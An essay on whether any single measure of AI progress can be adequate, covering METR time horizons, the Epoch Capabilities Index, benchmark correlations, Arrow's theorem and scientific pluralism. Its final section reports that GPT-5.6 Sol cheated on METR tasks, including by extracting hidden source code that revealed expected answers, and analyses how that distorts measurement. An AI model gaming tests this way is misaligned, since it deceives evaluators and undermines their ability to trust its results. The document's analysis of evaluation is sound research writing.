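# Can one account of AI progress be true, and what are conflicting expert judgements worth?

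## What is being claimed when someone says how fast AI is progressing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in the 2020s, and governments, companies and newspapers want to know how quickly. Most of the argument is about large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce prose and computer code, and agents, which are language models equipped with tools so that they can carry out long jobs with little supervision. Laboratories and independent research groups publish figures on what these systems can do, but competent people who read the figures still describe the pace in opposite terms. This disagreement raises two questions. Can a single account (one number, report or story offered as the adequate statement of how AI is progressing) be right? And what should a reader make of experts who disagree?

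In February 2026, Matt Shumer, an investor who runs the AI writing company Otherside AI, published an essay claiming that AI was coming for any job done in front of a computer. He wrote that he had described an app to an agent, which produced tens of thousands of lines of code and then tested the result. James Landay, a cofounder of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the essay overstated AI's role in software. He argued that the tools speed programmers up but still make mistakes, and that success at coding is weak evidence about other professions, because a machine can run code to see whether it works and many jobs have no such check. Eadicicco, who reported the disagreement for CNN in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, attributed part of it to people using different products and calling them all AI.

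### Different products under one name

The venture firm Menlo Ventures estimated in June 2025 that only 3% of AI users paid for it, and agents of the kind Shumer used came with the paid plans. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told CNN that the free tier was like an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid tier like a seasoned one. In April, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy described one group who had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and laughed at the blunders, and another who used the newest models for professional programming, mathematics and research. Both groups could be reporting accurately. The programmer Willison noted that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, so when asked, it gives April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff.

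This explains a good deal, though probably less than its supporters think. It is convenient for companies that sell AI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* describes OpenAI making the same argument in November 2025. The explanation is also old. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, remarked in December 2023, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, that nearly everyone in his audiences had used free ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4. Free products have improved a great deal since then, but the split remains. Landay himself sees little difference between free and paid AI, since companies keep moving advanced features to the free tier.

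What people see of AI depends on their skill as well as on the product they use. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, although people for whom the tools work badly presumably give up and never become experienced users. What people see also depends on access. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies hold unreleased models stronger than anything the public can use.

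Well-informed people also disagree. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* contrasts the views of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Brockman says he is "70 to 80% there" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Marcus calls language models deeply flawed imitators. Their disagreement is hard to attribute to one of them having tried only the free version.

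### Test scores, real work and forecasts

Some of these people are also talking about different things. "AI progress" can mean what systems score on tests, what they achieve in real work, or what will happen next, and a claim about the pace of AI can shift from one meaning to another without anyone noticing. Shumer, for example, reported what an agent did on one piece of work and inferred from it what would happen to everyone's job.

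A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Researchers run the model inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. The harness can change the score. For example, OpenAI reported that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a prominent one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, as a kind of general IQ score for AI.

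A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in 12 hours.

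Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's results: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show the limit of its ability.

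OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, makes a claim about real work. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The figures are more realistic than exam results because researchers actually handed these jobs to agents. They are also harder to interpret because part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, a warning that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*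 notes that OpenAI's measures of research activity do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress.

A forecast is another kind of claim. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI, roughly AI far more capable than any human, may arrive as soon as next year. A reader could believe every number in the last three paragraphs and still either accept or reject that forecast.

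METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) warns against treating test results as results at work. It says that capabilities were rising very rapidly "in some sense" and that the connection to real-world impact was unclear. The main reason, according to Lee, is that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas a task at work often depends on other people, its goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

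Naam tries to quantify the difference. He calculates that, at 80% success, agents handle tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI (the second figure includes an upward adjustment of his own). Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The figures are not fully comparable, because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may do the same job up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the estimated horizons three or four times longer. The charts therefore do seem to be a poor guide to work inside AI companies, as Naam complains. He allows that they may be correct about performance on the benchmark, which is all a test score measures.

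Poor results at work are just as unreliable a guide to what a model can do. In 2025 sceptics often cited an MIT study as showing that 95% of corporate AI pilots brought little or no return. Understanding AI checked the study and found that the 95% referred to custom enterprise tools, while 40% of pilots based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation. Even if the 95% had covered all pilots, it might have reflected the firms more than the models. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s, largely because owners had to redesign the buildings first.

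Forecasts also need a premise about whether a trend will hold. Naam checks one fast scenario from 2025 and finds a roughly hundredfold shortfall in real work. A hundredfold is less than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months, METR's rate for its original chart. Naam's case against the fast forecasts therefore depends heavily on his other finding, that the gap is widening. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected too little progress and company leaders slightly too much. That is some reason to discount the usual complaint about hype, but it doesn't show whether the next 18 months will resemble the last.

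Todd's finding also shows how often "fast" means "faster than expected". In the same year, OpenAI's chief scientist called progress surprisingly slow (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*). He and Todd could agree on every measurement and differ only in what they had expected.

### Three ways to doubt a single account

Someone who says that no single account of AI progress is adequate might mean that every summary omits something, that every summary rests on choices a competent person could contest, or that there is no fact that could make a summary correct. The third claim is by far the most radical. People tend to infer it from the first two, which do not support it.

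It is easy to show that a measure of AI progress leaves things out. In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph covers software tasks and omits, for example, whether a model can watch a new film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR has since widened its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) highlights that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful, a result that no single time horizon would reveal.

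The choices behind the METR graph are also easy to find. Marcus thinks 50% success is far too low a bar, and the 80% version of the graph has a similar shape but much lower values. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to METR's reliance on tasks that a computer can score automatically. He also considers the people whose working times set the scale a small and biased sample.

Even if all of this is right, a claim can leave things out and still be true or false, as a report that it is 18 degrees in Oslo can be without mentioning the wind. METR's 50% and 80% curves measure different things, and they can both be correct. Marcus doesn't dispute that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that set off the panic, solved nearly everything METR had at the 50% level, but he doubts that this is the level worth caring about. If anything, contestable choices leave us with too many facts and an argument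 over which of them should get the most emphasis.

So the no-fact view needs its own argument, and Lewis (2026) offers a decent one in *General capability*. He points out that claims about speed require an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. He thinks AI capability has no such scale. Suppose three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 on some benchmark, so that progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 400, 1,600 and 3,600, and progress now looks like it is accelerating, because the second step is larger than the first. Taking square roots instead gives about 4.5, 6.3 and 7.7, and progress looks like it is slowing down. All three versions rank the models in the same order. If the scores support only that ranking, none of the versions is more correct than the others, and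 there is no fact about whether AI is accelerating on that benchmark.

The difficulty is in measuring *how much* better one model is than another. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can still roughly show which is better. He also writes of a "true" capability that our measures distort, which suggests that there is something to distort. People could tell hot from cold long before anyone had a thermometer with evenly spaced degrees. Some quantities also have good units already. A time horizon that goes from one hour to two has doubled, and that is a fact about hours of human work. Whether it is as big a gain in capability as going from one minute to two is much less clear, and there may be no answer. The no-fact view is therefore plausible for "how fast is AI improving in general?" but wrong for many narrower questions, including most of those that METR and OpenAI set out to measure.

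### The case for having a summary anyway

Decision-makers need a summary of AI progress that is short enough to use. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's founders wanted the public and policymakers to understand the pace of progress, and investors now study its chart too. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of the science on AI capabilities and risks. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that people need to understand where the technology is likely to go if they are to have a say in it. A legislator who distrusts every summary still has to vote, and will rely on some picture of AI to do so, perhaps one from a free chatbot.

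Calling the question complicated can also be a way to avoid examining the evidence. In *No One Knows Anything About AI*, Newport compared two reports about programming in 2025. The head of the AI company Perplexity claimed that AI tools had cut some of his engineers' tasks from three or four days to an hour, while a randomised trial by METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Newport concluded that nobody yet knew anything for sure about AI's impacts. One of his readers replied that this was an excuse to disengage, since engineers already knew a great deal about where the tools worked and where they failed. The reader has a point. A quick comparison shows that the two reports could both be true, since one is an executive's claim about his own staff and the other is a controlled experiment on a particular group of programmers.

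How good the summary has to be depends on the decision. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates views about AI's direction from views about its speed and scale. A government deciding whether to hire its own AI testers can perhaps act on direction alone, so a rough ranking of old and new models may be enough. To judge whether a law due in 2028 will come too late, it needs a rate, and the choice of tasks, success threshold and measurement scale can change the answer.

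## Can one number or one description capture what AI systems can do?

A government that wants a rough ranking of old and new models could start with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index itself is independent and combines 41 benchmarks.

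### How the index turns many scores into one

No single benchmark can track progress for long. A new one is often so hard that every model scores close to zero, and within a few years the best models get nearly everything right. Developers also test their models on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of a model with a benchmark.

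Epoch AI compares models that were tested on different benchmarks by using item response theory, which examination boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Suppose two models have no benchmark in common, but a third model has been tested on one benchmark from each. The third model's scores give some idea of which benchmark is harder, so the other two models can be compared. With enough of these overlaps, the method can place every model and every benchmark on one scale.

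Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score climbs towards 100% for more capable models and falls towards 0% for less capable ones, and the slope determines how quickly.

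Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the formula gives an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score comes from an α(C − D) of 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

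In practice nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer finds the values that best fit the scores. If a new model scored 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, the first score would imply a capability of about 150 and the second about 140. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, the least-squares method that Ho and colleagues used gives a compromise of a little over 148. This is nearer to 150 because ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so a point of capability changes the score more there. At that capability, the formula predicts 65% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML. The single number leaves out the differences between these predictions and the actual scores, which statisticians call residuals.

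Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A score of 160 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

At the beginning of September 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Epoch AI's index at 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). Each score is an estimate with a 90% interval about six points wide, so the order of the four models means little. The long-run trend is much clearer, as the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The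 index alone can't show whether AI's help with research contributed to that rise.

### How much one dimension explains

Ho and colleagues write that the assumption behind the index, that one number can capture a model's capabilities, is "of course not the case". They adopted it to test how well the simplest possible method would work, and it worked quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.81, which roughly means that they accounted for 81% of the variation in the actual scores. The average was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

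Benchmarks also tend to rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

Principal-component analysis tests the same idea without assuming a logistic curve. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. These sums are called components. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and mostly similar, so it works much like an ordinary average. The second component captured barely more variance than expected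 from random data, and the others captured so little that they could be noise.

Psychologists have found patterns like this for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Ilić (*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, 2023) looked for a general factor in two public leaderboards, the larger covering 1,232 models, and attributed 85% of the variance to it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024) found that the first component captured about 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Burnell and colleagues (*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors: reasoning, comprehension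 and language modelling.

So the share depends a lot on which models and tests go into the analysis. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that the results conflict because the tests were too narrow. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most human abilities, and AI may need a different set. The older leaderboards also contained mostly short text questions, whereas Epoch AI's data include tests in which agents operate computers and models watch videos. It isn't surprising that one factor explains less of such a mixture.

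Even a very large general factor would not show that AI is close to doing everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. For example, a batch of pocket calculators, some well made and some faulty, could have a strong general factor for arithmetic even though none of them could write a letter.

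We should also expect strong correlations because newer AI models tend to be better at most things. A sample that spans several years will therefore produce a large first component even if the underlying abilities are separate. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, height and running speed are correlated because all three increase with age, even though vocabulary and running speed are different abilities. I would want to see the same analysis on models from a single month, but too few of them have enough scores.

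The same problem affects one of the more impressive results in Ho and colleagues' paper, an R² of 0.85 between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Both measures rise over time, so some agreement is expected. But scores on individual benchmarks also rise over time, and their median R² was only 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Combining the benchmarks therefore seems to add information beyond the shared upward trend.

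### What the second dimension adds

Epoch AI's second component gives positive weights to tests in which agents operate computers or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest mathematics problems. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a related pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two models with the same general score can therefore be suited to different jobs.

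One part of this pattern, the weakness of Anthropic's models at mathematics, has since disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. The weakness was apparently specific to Anthropic's 2025 models rather than a lasting feature of how AI abilities relate to one another.

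Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for jobs that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a high index value is a good reason to expect competence at such a job, but in the contingent world, competence depends on whether a developer has trained the model on something similar.

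Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. There is also some evidence against the contingent world. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. This is a developer's account of its own product, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on related tasks. An independent test on an unusual task would be more informative, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

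### Uneven abilities

A model can score very differently on two benchmarks without being jagged. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath. One capability value can account for both scores, because FrontierMath is harder. A reversal, where one model is well ahead of another on one test but well behind it on a second, is more of a problem for the index, because its formula gives the more capable model a higher expected score on every benchmark.

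The ranking of the leading models of 2026 depends on the test. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares the two models on tests with similar set-ups. Astra leads by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and by 64.6% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Fable leads by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The two are nearly level on OSWorld 2, which tests computer use.

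The November models are uneven too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while Astra scores 29.8%. Fable 5.2 also beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the software benchmark FrontierSWE, by 69.9% to 61.2%, but Gemini is slightly ahead on AutomationBench. Progress between versions is also uneven. Fable 5.2 gained 37 percentage points over Fable 5.1 on RoboDojo and 14 on FrontierSWE.

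Jaggedness usually also involves a comparison with people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a person's skill at one task can often predict their skill at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of AI. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of whether a 2026 model would make the same mistake. But the term is still in use, and Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

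Mitchell's claim is consistent with the high correlations between benchmarks, because the two concern different comparisons. The correlations show that a model which beats other models at one thing usually beats them at another. Jaggedness concerns which tasks a given model does well. If every model failed at something that any ten-year-old can do, the index would give that task a high difficulty, and one number could still summarize how the models compare. Because the index sets difficulty by the performance of models, a good fit is no evidence that AI has a humanlike spread of abilities.

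### Close rankings depend on the weights

Ranking models overall requires deciding how much each task counts. Suppose model X scores 90 on coding and 40 on research, and model Y scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, X leads by 65 to 62.5. If coding counts for 40% and research for 60%, Y leads by 63 to 60. Y leads whenever coding counts for less than about 45%, and a buyer can't determine from the scores how much coding should count.

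Whether Astra or Fable 5.1 ranks higher depends on how the tests are weighted. An equal average of AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam puts Astra ahead by 49.3 to 48.2, while a 40/60 split puts Fable ahead by 51.6 to 50.9. Changing the tests in a published index also affected their ranking in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in about a week, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* recounts. Fable led Astra by 66 to 61 at first, and by 57 to 55 after the company added new tests and dropped one that had become too easy. The next version added tests of terminal use and workflow automation, and the two models tied at 53. A reader who saw only the scores might have thought that both models had become worse.

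Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks, though it does not set their weights by hand. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows the effect of benchmark selection by recalculating models' scores from one field's benchmarks at a time. For example, a model that does better at mathematics than its other results would suggest might have a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155.

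The choice matters much less for models that are far apart. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's formula gives them expected scores of 72% and 4% on ARC-AGI, and 59% and 23% on WeirdML. Any weighting of those two tests puts GPT-5 first. An index is therefore good for comparing models from different years but poor for identifying the best current model.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

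An obvious way to avoid choosing weights is to treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, and let the majority decide. This can fail with only three of each:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 55 | 80 | 60 |
| Vision | 65 | 40 | 75 |

Model A beats model B on coding and vision, B beats model C on coding and mathematics, and C beats A on mathematics and vision. Each model loses to another on two of the three tasks, so no model is best by a majority of tasks.

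The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns rules that start from each task's ranking of the models and produce an overall ranking. It assumes at least three models and a finite number of tasks, and it asks for the following:

- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings, and always yields a complete and consistent order. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
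- If every task puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on where some other model comes (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single task determines the overall ranking regardless of all the others.

Arrow showed that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent order. Counting each model's head-to-head wins across all tasks does produce one, but it violates independence. Suppose three tasks rank the models P, Q, R and two tasks rank them Q, R, P. If only P and Q are compared, P wins by three tasks to two. Once R is added, P has six wins and Q has seven, so Q takes first place, even though R loses to Q on every task and neither P nor Q has changed.

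The theorem doesn't show that such problems are common. If the models ranked in the same order on every task, any sensible rule would return that order. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examines how large the problem is in practice. It measures a benchmark's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs between tasks, and its sensitivity by how far the overall ranking moves after changes that ought to be irrelevant. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, greater diversity went with greater sensitivity.

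It is hard for a summary to be both broad and stable. If all of a benchmark's tasks rank models the same way, the overall ranking is stable, but most of the tasks are redundant. Adding tasks that measure something different makes the benchmark more informative but its overall ranking less stable. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 between categories suggests that its index is some way from the worst case, at least for models that are far apart.

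### What numerical scores buy

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Benchmarks usually supply scores, which also show the size of each gap. Averaging the scores in the table above gives 70 for A, 63.3 for B and 61.7 for C, which removes the circle. C beats A on two of the three tasks, but A's lead in coding is large enough to give it the higher average.

Averaging scores requires gaps to mean the same thing on different tasks. Suppose the vision test's designers adopt stricter marking, so that C's score falls from 75 to 60, A's from 65 to 20 and B's from 40 to 5. The order on vision stays the same, but the averages are now 56.7 for C, 55 for A and 51.7 for B. C has moved from last place overall to first because of a decision about marking. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that numerical scores don't remove Arrow's impossibility unless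 the size of a gap on one scale can be compared with the size of a gap on another.

The Epoch index uses the slope of each benchmark's logistic curve to convert scores into points of capability, rather than treating ten percentage points on ARC-AGI as equal to ten on WeirdML. This is better than a plain average because it accounts for some tests being harder or spreading models out more. But the conversion is only as good as the assumption that one capability lies behind all the scores, which Ho and colleagues say is false. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis makes the related complaint that modelling assumptions determine the distances between values on the index, as they do for IQ.

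The index doesn't fully satisfy Arrow's independence condition either. Epoch AI estimates all the values together and warns that new results can slightly shift the values of models whose own scores have not changed. In principle, a new model could reverse the order of two models with close values. A shift of a fraction of a point matters little, though, because the intervals are six points wide.

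### Can several partial descriptions all be true?

A table with separate scores for coding, mathematics, vision and other skills avoids some of these difficulties. It needs no weights, because it isn't meant to identify an overall winner. A long enough table might give a complete account of what AI can do, though philosophers of science disagree about whether to expect complete accounts of this kind in general.

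Kellert, Longino and Waters (2006), in *Scientific Pluralism*, argue that some phenomena may need several accounts that nobody can merge into one. They leave open which phenomena these are, to be settled case by case. Longino's example is research on human behaviour. Behaviour geneticists compare relatives to see how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genes, while other researchers study differences between families and neighbourhoods. Each group divides up the possible causes in its own way and holds constant some of what the other group studies, so their results don't simply combine into one fuller account.

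Measurements of AI are similar. METR orders tasks by how long they take a person, and Epoch AI orders benchmarks by how well models do on them, so the two orders can differ. Most models may fail a task that takes a person ten seconds. That task would be short on METR's scale and difficult on Epoch's, and both placements would be correct.

Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) partly answers the worry that pluralism makes every account as good as any other. She holds that scientists always work from a particular perspective, with its own instruments, methods and questions, but that the world still determines whether their claims are true. One of her examples is the atomic nucleus. Physicists modelled it as a drop of liquid, in which the particles move collectively, and also as a set of shells, in which each particle moves almost independently. The drop model helped explain fission,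 and the shell model explained why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are unusually stable. The two models conflict if taken literally, but Massimi thinks models like these can give real knowledge by helping scientists work out what is possible.

A monist, who thinks that science should aim at one complete account, can reply that the conflict was a sign of unfinished work. Aage Bohr, Ben Mottelson and James Rainwater later connected the collective motion of the nucleus with the motion of its individual particles, and shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. AI researchers may likewise add a second dimension, then several more, and arrive at a theory that predicts which tasks a given model can do. Such a theory would be a great improvement on Claudiness, and nothing in the benchmark data rules it out.

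Even if the monist's theory perfectly predicted every score of every model, it would not justify ranking models by a single number. A hospital and a software company could both accept the theory and still rank the models differently, because they want them for different work and would give the scores different weights. Those weights depend on what people need, so even a complete theory of AI capabilities would not include them.

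Monists and pluralists can agree on a simple test for whether two accounts are compatible. Two accounts can both be true if they answer different questions, but not if they give different values for the same observable quantity. "Astra is better at automating business workflows" and "Fable 5.1 is better at difficult academic questions" can both be true, as can a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160. But if one person forecasts that the next Claude model will score 40% on a test and another forecasts 70% on the same test under the same conditions, at least one of them is wrong, even if they have different perspectives.

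The test can also show that people have described the quantity too loosely. Journal du Net gives Astra's score on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 as 64.6%, and Hindustan Times gives it as 68.1%. If both scores come from the same test with the same setup, at least one is wrong. If the testers used different harnesses or settings, both may be right, because "Astra's score on Terminal-Bench Science" could then refer to either result.

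## Why do careful tests of the same system give different results?

In June 2026 METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same attempts at the same tasks and differ only in how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

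### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, which take a person anything from one second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

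This is the same logistic curve as in the Epoch index, but with human working time in place of a difficulty estimated from models' scores. Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is a little over an hour.

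### Three ways to count cheating

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a 20-hour task, and we have no other evidence about its horizon. Two attempts succeed without cheating, two fail, and four pass by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 25% and the model's horizon would be below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75% and the horizon would be above 20 hours. If the tester throws out the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon would be exactly 20 hours.

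METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, but this figure is an extrapolation because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval therefore ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.

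These figures measure different things. The 11.3 hours reflects how often Sol finishes a job within the rules, so it matters to someone who wants usable work from the model. The 270 hours reflects how often Sol can pass by any means, which matters more to someone designing a test that models can't cheat on. The 71 hours would describe how Sol does when it doesn't cheat if the remaining attempts were representative, but they probably aren't.

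None of the three shows how well Sol would do if it tried to solve every task honestly. It may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewording them might give a better measure.

Even Sol's rank depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. That seems reasonable, though it means METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion.

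### The software around the model

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

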